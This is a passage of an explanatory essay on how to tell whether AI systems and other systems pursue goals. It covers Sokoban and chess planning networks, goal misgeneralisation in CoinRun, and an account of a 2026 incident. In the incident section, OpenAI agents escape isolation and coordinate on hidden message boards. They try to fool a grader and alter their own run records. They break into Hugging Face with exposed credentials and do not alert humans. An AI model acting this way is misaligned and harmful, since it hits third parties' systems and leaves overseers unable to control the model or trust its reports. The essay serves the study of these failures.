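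Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Each network tried moves, and training made the moves that led to reward more likely. The researchers did not give it the rules of the game or a method for searching through future moves. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

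Their network, called DRC, keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers based on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. This resembles the Game of Life, except that training sets the rule, a square can hold many different values, and each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before every move. It keeps its numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

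After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in way to simulate the results of its actions. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move, which improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. The board doesn't change during the wait, so a network that only reacted to the board would gain nothing. The improvement suggests that the network was working something out during the wait, but it doesn't show what that was.

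### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC network. They trained a linear probe, a very simple program that reads information from a network's internal numbers, to predict whether the next box to leave each square would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it. For each of these five answers, the probe multiplied the square's 32 numbers by 32 weights and added up the results. It then picked the answer with the highest total.

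These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. A probe with only 160 weights could hardly work out the route by itself, so the network must already have represented it.

The probe's outputs, drawn on the board, formed lines of arrows from boxes to targets. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, often along several routes at once. In one level, the first route took a box through a corridor where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Within a few rounds of calculation, a longer route replaced it. When two routes led to the same target, the network redirected one of the boxes.

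Bush and colleagues also changed the levels during play. When they put a new wall across a planned route, the arrows formed another route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old one. When they removed the agent from the board, which never happened in training, the arrows still connected boxes to targets. These are selected examples from levels the researchers designed by hand, so they show that the network can do these things, but not how often it does.

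### Rewriting the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the arrows to test whether they guided the agent. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. On the squares of the short route, they raised the score for "never" by adding the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the network's 32 numbers. At the start of the longer route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They changed the arrows for the agent's path in some levels and the arrows for a box in others.

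The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers made edits of similar size with random weights:

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

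The effects of the random edits varied greatly, but the difference was large in every layer, except for box routes in the first. After the edit, the plan detected by the probe usually changed along with the behaviour, which suggests that the network recalculated its route rather than finding another by chance.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on standard levels, which a player can't solve by going for the nearest reward. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's arrow changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, and in 82.5% they could send the box in at least one of the three other directions. Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7% of cases, so the plan seems to be mainly about where the boxes should go.

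The network did not follow every edit. It tended to ignore an arrow that would have left a box stuck, and when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor route on it, it usually found a better one and followed that. We would expect this from a system with a goal, because such a system corrects disturbances to its plan as well as to the board. But the network might have recovered by copying its old plan, which the other squares still held because the researchers edited only one square at a time. Editing the whole route and then stopping the edits would help to separate the two explanations.

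### Paying for time to think

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which started in the first five steps of a level. They suspected that the network was gaining time to improve its plan. At the start of a cycle, the plan scored 51% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 68% at similar moments in other games. The plan also improved faster during cycles than outside them.

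Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. The team also stopped the network just as it was about to circle and made it wait for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Finally, they retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more the network stood still instead of circling.

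This is delayed gratification with a known cause, because the detour mostly disappears when that cause is removed. The sorting lists never passed a test like this. Waiting also prevents greedy mistakes. In levels that the network could solve only with extra time, going without that time led it to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned a quick point but made the level impossible to finish.

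### How local rules make a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights. They often didn't need a probe, because a single number at a square stands for a direction. If the number for "right" is high, a box on that square will go right.

The network starts short lines of arrows beside the boxes and targets. Another set of weights then copies each arrow onto the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights allow a line to turn, so it usually turns only when it can't go straight. Obstacles produce negative values, which the copying weights carry back along the line. This erases the line's last few steps and lets another branch grow. When two lines conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

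Each square has 96 of these numbers, and 59 of them represent paths. When the researchers erased what those 59 had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path numbers reduced it by 41.3%. The network had trained only on small boards, but manually strengthening the copying weights by a factor of 1.4 kept longer routes stable and allowed it to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares.

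This mechanism may explain how training reached a planning procedure by small steps. A line of one arrow helps when a box is next to its target, and each added arrow helps with boxes further away.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the procedure a search. Bush and colleagues say it strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved the word for a process that compares several plans by their predicted value and picks the best. They found no sign of such values in the network, but had low confidence in this result. The later finding that stronger lines suppress weaker ones shows a kind of competition, but a line's strength isn't obviously a score for how good the plan is. The network plans towards a goal, but it is therefore unclear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser, which requires an explicit objective.

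### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network then has to choose a move in a single pass through its layers, so any looking ahead must happen within that pass.

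The researchers chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They then copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered position into the original and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the winning line. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first. Blocking one such connection also made the correct first move less likely. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

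*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

The network doesn't always play the winning move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer would choose if the calculation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the network played a different one. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these "forgotten" puzzles too. In 97% of cases, the network's separate output for estimating the chance of winning gave a higher value for the correct move than for the one played.

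Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers gave more weight to safety, such as protecting the king, and less to attack. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The preference probably helps in most games, since sacrifices are usually bad moves. In these positions, though, assuming that the network plays safe predicts its moves better than assuming that it plays to win.

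### Heuristics or a goal?

Some people think that networks like these have no goals and contain only a large collection of rules of thumb. In the simplest version of this view, each rule reacts to a feature of the current board, such as a box next to a target or an undefended queen. Enough of these rules could look like planning to someone who only watched the moves.

The interventions rule out this simple version for the positions the researchers tested. In Sokoban, editing a stored arrow on a square that the box hasn't reached sends the box along another route. If the network followed a rule that reacts only to the present board, the edit would make no difference, because such a rule doesn't use the arrow. In chess, blocking information about a later move makes the network less likely to find the right first move.

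A better version lets the rules react to the network's internal numbers as well as to the board. This fairly describes the Sokoban network, where each weight only extends, turns or erases a line of arrows. No single rule contains the solution to the level, but together the rules produce a plan, just as comparisons between neighbouring numbers alone produced a sorted list. To predict what the network will do when a wall appears, it is easier to work out which routes still lead to the targets than to trace all the weights, although we can learn about the network's quirks from the weights, such as its bias towards straight lines.

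The chess network gives the heuristics view more support. Both look-ahead and a learned preference for safety affect its choice of move, and the preference sometimes overrides the look-ahead. Finding a planning procedure inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour.

The interventions also don't show what goal either network would plan towards in unfamiliar surroundings. Editing an arrow shows that the plan steers the agent, but a network can plan well towards a goal that its programmers didn't intend.

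### Two goals that agree until the coin moves

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In training, it makes no difference whether the agent is looking for doors or for red things. If it then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may head for the objects.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

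The trained agent still avoided the hazards, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the goal its programmers intended. This failure doesn't depend on whether the agent searches or plans internally.

A short calculation shows why training can't tell the two goals apart. Suppose the coin is in a random place in a share *d* of the training levels, and an agent that simply runs to the end happens to touch such a coin with probability *q*. Its average reward is:

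10 × [1 − d × (1 − q)]

If the coin never moves (*d* = 0), an agent that ignores it earns the full 10 points, as much as one that looks for it. If the coin moves in a tenth of levels and the agent touches half of the moved coins by luck, it earns 9.5 on average. Looking for the coin then earns more, so training should favour it. As we would expect, Langosco and colleagues found that agents misgeneralised less the more often they moved the coin in training.

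The training levels don't need to cover every possible coin position. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere. When the coin was always at the end in training and in the middle at test, the agent typically ignored it.

Points alone don't show whether the agent is aiming for the coin, because it picks up some coins just by running into them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The agent did 3.63% better than a baseline in the test, but the paper notes that this could come just from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. It also reports that a different kind of agent learned to go for the coin after practising in the test levels without any reward.

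Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't looking for it, but not what it was looking for. It might have learned to reach the end of the level, to reach the wall beside the coin, or just to keep running right. Putting a similar wall in the middle of the level, or starting the agent at the right-hand end, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Testing a single language model

A language model's goal often comes from an instruction, so researchers can choose a goal and test whether the model works towards it. But a model can fail to reach the goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) argues that only the second kind of failure counts against goal-directedness.

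Suppose a model can weigh a box correctly and pick the largest number from a list. We ask it to bring us the heaviest of five boxes. It weighs two, brings the heavier one and reports that it has finished. This method finds the heaviest box 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice and 100% for weighing all five. The model has achieved only a quarter of the improvement over guessing that it was capable of, 20 percentage points out of 80. If its scale had been broken, the same result would tell us little about its goal.

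Everitt and colleagues applied this idea to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, using four main tasks that required models to combine several abilities. Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed. This result describes models from early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. It also depends on how well the researchers measured the separate abilities. Combining abilities over a long task may be a further ability, and a model that lacks it would look unwilling to use its abilities when it was unable to combine them.

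*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by first testing an agent's abilities and then changing its surroundings. Some changes, such as mirroring a maze, leave the task equally hard. The agent handled these well, along with tasks where it had to reach one goal to reach another. It did worse as tasks got harder, which may only show the limits of its ability. It was also distracted by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

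The distraction is more worrying, because an irrelevant cue doesn't make the real goal harder to reach. As with the red objects in the maze, the agent may respond partly to things that usually go with a goal. It could also have misread the cue as part of its instructions. Telling it beforehand to ignore the cue would be a simple test of this, because a distraction caused by misunderstanding should then disappear.

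The same study used probes to test whether the model contained information about the goal before and after it reasoned about the task. As in Sokoban, finding this information wouldn't prove that the model acts on it. Researchers could test this by changing the goal location represented inside the model without changing the written instruction, then checking whether the agent goes to the new location.

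## Groups of AI agents and the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Companies increasingly give work to many AI agents at once. An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs and carry out a long task without a person directing each step. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues considered it speculative that a group of advanced agents could pursue a goal of its own, and knew of no example. A possible example came in July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

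On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The reports largely agree about what the agents did, but not about what the agents were trying to achieve.

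### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

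OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the group. About 95% of those that did ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. All of them got their software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used this service to leave a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

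Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to notice it in their records.

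The agents reached the internet, and then Hugging Face's systems, by combining software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, hundreds of them dropped other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

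Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had a model identify motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one. The model found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

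The difference matters because a stolen solution helps only agents with that task, while a way to fool the grader would help every stuck agent. Wijk and colleagues did not check the model's classifications in detail, but their reading fits better with the agents already having the flags. The reports also differ on whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI writes that the group completed its objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July it still had no general way to fool the grader. Both could be right if OpenAI means breaking into Hugging Face and Wijk and colleagues mean passing the test.

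### Coordinators, specialists and shared rules

At first, the agents used the message board much as termites use a mound. They reacted to what others had left there, and nobody had designed the arrangement. But messages, unlike the soil pellets termites leave, can contain assignments, and some agents soon began directing others.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget, so it could keep working for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI has withheld, sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable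 to this coordinator.

The coordinator divided the problem into three projects. One was an attempt to replace the programs in the impossible tasks with versions that an agent could break into, another to alter the records of the agents' runs, and the third to interfere with the grading. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, in which members of the group specialised in different parts of the work.

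The agents also developed rules for sharing things. A file could have an owner, and an agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. The first mailbox never received a message. The second came about five hours later, when the board had become too crowded to read easily, and the idea spread after another agent copied it. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check who wrote them.

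The agents often coordinated badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Several made confident but wrong predictions about when the computers they ran on would next restart.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues think that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't, however long it ran. The clearest example is what the group learned about the grader. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees what happens next. But some agents left behind small programs that could report to the board afterwards, and one of these revealed the beginning of the command that started the grading. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is an emergent capability, because the group could learn something that no member could learn alone, but it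 doesn't show that the group had an emergent goal.

### Agents that gave up their runs

Leaving such a program behind could interfere with an agent's grading, and the agent gained nothing from the report. Other experiments were riskier. To find out whether a program would restart in an easier version, an agent had to shut down the only copy it could use for its task. If the program didn't come back, the agent would almost certainly fail.

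The main coordinator often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to shut down its program, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went ahead. A different agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left.

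The last remark suggests that the sacrifice may have cost less than it seems. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each. If it counts another agent's pass as worth *w* of its own, it should volunteer when:

w × 500 × 0.01 > 0.02

This is true whenever *w* is more than 0.004, so the agent only needs to care about another agent's result 1/250 as much as its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, *w* would have to be more than 0.1. The poisoned agents that volunteered must therefore have given some weight to other agents' success, but they did not necessarily put the group first.

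The agent that had the idea of leaving reporting programs behind behaved as this calculation predicts. It had prepared an ambitious one for the end of its run, but by then it was over 90% confident that it already had a usable flag. It estimated that the program was more likely to ruin its result than to help, and deleted the program minutes before submitting.

A few agents objected to the attack itself. One judged it malicious and stayed out. Another kept using its access to Hugging Face but decided not to delete or restart any machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting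 a human, and none that alerted one.

### How people came to see a group

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training | Around 26 May, an internal team saw a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym test | A security alert led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped |
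| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared software service until it failed | Staff found a break-in, replaced the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up new boards and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI investigated a new alert on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and announced this on 21 July |

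OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a break-in, so they repaired the software and changed the access rules. This made sense if the danger was one weak point in the system, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way to communicate.

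In its first public account, OpenAI said that more than one model was involved. Cotra assumed from this that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had heard that agents were leaving notes, but thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries that a model writes for itself. She also expected that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. The investigation showed that she was wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated, and their aim. She was also surprised that they took risks for one another and put so much effort into altering their own records.

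Even with access to OpenAI's records, the investigators took weeks to see how the group was organised. They began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of single agents' actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. These came from a search for signs of intrusion and contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. Wijk and colleagues were still unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. At first, they also mistook "PHASEONE", which was part of an agent's name, for a stage of a project. On their third visit, they received a nearly complete set of about 1,300 transcripts. They could then match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow a project from one agent to the next for the first time.

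### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that account comes from OpenAI alone.

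They also couldn't experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could read what agents had written before acting, but they couldn't change an agent's situation and see what it did. An agent's stated reason is useful evidence, but it may not be what caused the action.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had altered the record so that it differed from what happened. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed better-hidden ones.

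Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. This matters most for judging whether the group had a goal, because a model that summarises thousands of scattered messages may describe them as a single plan.

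### Was the group a collective agent?

To count as a collective agent, the group needs a goal that predicts its behaviour better than its members' goals do. The most plausible such goal is to find a method that everyone on the board could use to pass impossible tasks.

The projects continued when members left, which supports this reading. Agents that were about to finish made the first attempts to learn about the grader on 9 July. The main coordinator later gave the project to a series of new owners, and the attempt that revealed the grading command came on 11 July from an agent recruited for it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software service.

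One episode resembles a perturbation test. A team had put a modified program, owned by one of its agents, in shared storage. The program disappeared, and the owner didn't respond. Another member checked its own copy and considered whether breaking the rule that only the owner could write there would be worse than leaving the program missing. It announced a countdown, received no veto and put the program back. The owner accepted the takeover when it returned. The team had restored what it needed through a different member. It had responded to the loss itself, unlike the eater in the Game of Life.

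However, nearly all the members were copies of one model, and most had the same problem. OpenAI reviewed its training and found that some agents had earned rewards by exploiting flaws in their environments. Some had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. The rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the main model. In May, one agent had already used somebody else's login to search Hugging Face for a missing file. Each copy could therefore have joined the group already persistent and willing to cheat and cooperate.

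The events of early July support this explanation. When OpenAI replaced the software service on 6 July, it erased the message board. Tests resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July new agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. These agents had the same training as the earlier ones but none of their messages to work from. This suggests that the tendency to communicate belonged to each agent rather than to the group, unlike the pricing programs' high prices, which depended on the pair.

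Feedback may also have contributed to the rush to attack Hugging Face. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Every agent that joined gave the next one more reason to join, much as each army ant strengthens the trail that others follow. The main coordinator seems to have lost interest once the work it assigned turned up no link to the test, but hundreds of other agents carried on.

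The way the attack ended doesn't show which reading is right. The central coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, and activity fell steeply. A group with a robust goal might replace them, and a new coordinator did appear on 13 July, when agents took control of the software service. But many members had gone by then, and Hugging Face shut out the rest soon afterwards, so we can't tell how far the group would have recovered.

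The group goal predicts the agents' behaviour from 9 to 11 July better than the assumption that each agent only wanted to pass its own task. Agents that wanted only that would not have spent their last hours on experiments that could help only others. But the agents' separate goals predict almost as much if each agent also gave some weight to its peers' success. The group was a collective agent in roughly the weak sense that an ant colony choosing a nest is one. Its members seem to have shared its goal already, so the goal was not emergent in Hammond and colleagues' stricter sense, though the group's organisation and abilities were new.

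Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by telling one agent that the grader checks only the flag. An agent that cared only about its own score would submit the flag and leave, while one that also cared about its peers would post this on the board first. Once all the agents knew, those with either motive should finish their tasks and stop. If the group instead kept trying to break into other systems, the members' wish to pass the test would no longer explain its behaviour, and it would be much more plausible that a goal had formed within the group.

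### Measuring coordination in smaller groups

Investigators of an incident can't rerun the same agents separately for comparison, so measuring what a group adds requires controlled experiments. When several language models do better together than one model alone, researchers often say that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that they should measure this instead of assuming it. Its example is an experiment in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025).

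Riedl's groups of ten agents played a guessing game. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the group's result was too high or too low.

A made-up example shows why this can be hard. Suppose ten agents must each choose a whole number so that their numbers add up to 54. They all start with 5, so the total is 50, which is too low. If each agent adds 1, the total is 60, which is too high. If each then subtracts 1, the total returns to 50, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. They could reach 54 if four agents added 1 and the other six stayed at 5. That requires agents with the same goal to respond differently to the same feedback, which may be difficult for copies of one model.

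The experiment measured both redundancy and synergy. Redundancy is information that several agents each carry, such as when they all respond to "too low" by going up. Synergy is information that exists only in the combination of agents. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone shows whether the results match, but the two together do.

Each group played under one of three sets of instructions, assigned at random. One gave only the basic task, another also gave each agent a personality, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. With the basic instructions, groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment. Giving agents personalities made their roles more distinct. The instruction to think about the others also gave groups a more stable pattern of behaviour, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.

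Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups would succeed, but neither did alone. Their combined effect was 0.24 (*p* = 0.014), meaning that if there were no such effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. Agents did better when they had both a shared direction and different roles.

This is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't prove that coordination caused the success. Riedl randomly assigned the instructions but not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so the successful groups might have contained agents that were better at guessing for some other reason. The study used models such as GPT-4.1, which are much weaker than those in the Hugging Face incident, and its agents could not send messages or divide up work.

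High synergy can also arise without a goal, so a perturbation test would add the missing evidence. In the made-up game, researchers could wait until the group reached 54 and then fix one agent's guess at 9. If that agent had been guessing 5, the total would rise to 58, and the other agents would have to lower their guesses by a combined 4 to return to 54. If they did, the group would have a goal in the minimal sense used here, although the instructions had given that goal to every member. Researchers could then replace several agents with ones from other successful groups. If the new group had to learn the game again, the division of roles, unlike the goal, would belong to the original group.

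## Why goal pursuit is missed, wrongly attributed or not foreseen

In early July 2026, staff at OpenAI treated the work of a group of agents as an ordinary break-in. Someone watching a glider can make the opposite mistake and see an aim where there is only a rule. The eight cases vary widely in how well a supposed goal predicts what happens when somebody interferes:

| System | Parts | Candidate goal | Response to disturbance | Location of the goal | Evidence for a goal |
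|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life patterns | Grid cells | Keep travelling (glider) or keep a shape (eater) | Most changes destroy the glider; the eater recovers only from certain collisions | None found | Very weak |
| Simulated mouse | Sense of smell and a rule for turning | Reach the cheese | Recovers from a wrong turn; only a planner copes at once with swapped exits | The rule, or the planner's map and aim | Strong, but in an imagined case |
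| Self-sorting lists | 100 numbers | Increasing order | Put swapped numbers back; some rules get stuck at frozen ones | A local version in every number's rule | Strong for order, weak for detours |
| Bodies | Cells | Normal anatomy | Deformed tadpole faces move towards normal; flatworms can switch targets | Partly in voltage patterns, perhaps | Good for faces, mixed for flatworms, weak for frog legs |
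| Ant colonies | Ants | The best available nest | Keep their preference when researchers add decoys | Spread over the ants' rules for recruiting | Good |
| Markets | Trading or pricing programs | A low price (crash) or the usual high prices (pricing pairs) | The crash ended after a five-second pause; pricing pairs return to their usual prices | None for the crash; both tables together for a pair | None for the crash, strong for the pairs' return |
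| Planning networks | Adjustable weights and internal numbers | Boxes on targets, or a won game | The Sokoban network plans around new walls | Routes in the internal numbers; the final aim is less clear | Strong for Sokoban, mixed for chess |
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,200 agents | A way to pass impossible tasks | Replaced a lost program and passed work to new members | Each agent, and the message board | Moderate for a shared goal, weak for a goal of the group alone |

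Evidence of a goal is strongest for the systems that researchers could interfere with freely, such as the pricing programs and the Sokoban network, rather than for the most intricate ones. The Game of Life can run any computer program, but the evidence of a goal is stronger for a list of 100 numbers. Nobody could experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A weak entry in the last column can therefore mean either that the system has no goal or that nobody has run the right test.

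### Why goals get missed

People easily notice a body heading for a place, but prices and orderings have no visible destination. Plotting one firm's price against the other's can help, because each pair of prices becomes a dot. After a forced price cut, the dot leaves its usual spot and comes back within a few periods. Almost anyone would notice this on the graph, but the same return is easy to miss in two columns of accounts.

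We can also miss goal pursuit by observing at the wrong intervals. The pricing programs usually recovered within seven periods, so an inspector who checked every 20 periods could find the same prices each time and miss both the cut and the recovery. Someone who watched a deformed tadpole for an afternoon would stop too soon, because its face takes months to change.

A goal can be hardest to see when a system is very good at reaching it. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees all winter. The indoor temperature then shows no correlation with the weather or with the amount of gas the boiler burns. Someone with only these records might conclude that neither affects the room. Switching the heating off for one night would correct the mistake. Similarly, the treated flatworms looked normal until somebody cut them.

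An observer may also study the wrong set of parts. Ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and for 1,200 agents the number of possible groups has 362 digits. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have to start with parts that influence one another, such as cells joined by gap junctions or agents that exchange messages.

Studying parts one at a time can miss a goal even when the system's boundary is drawn correctly. One program's price table doesn't show where the pair will settle, because that also depends on the other program's table. Levin and Resnik also blame the choice of tools, arguing that the tools of physics reveal only chemistry. Looking inside a system can still help, as when researchers found the Sokoban network's plan by reading its internal numbers as a map of the board.

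### Why people see goals that are not there

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment in which they showed students a short silent film. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in purely geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, and many saw the large triangle as a bully.

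The shapes would fail any perturbation test. If we stuck a strip of tape across the screen, the triangle would pass straight under it, because the film is the same at every showing. But the students' mistake was reasonable. The shapes start moving without a push and seem to respond to one another, and in daily life things that do this are usually alive. Heider and Simmel had also arranged the movements with a goal in mind, so the students detected signs of a purpose but wrongly attributed it to the shapes.

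Observers can make the same mistake with groups. If each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already wanted to pass its test and help others before joining the group, an observer who attributes a new goal to the group is mistaking the members' goals for the group's.

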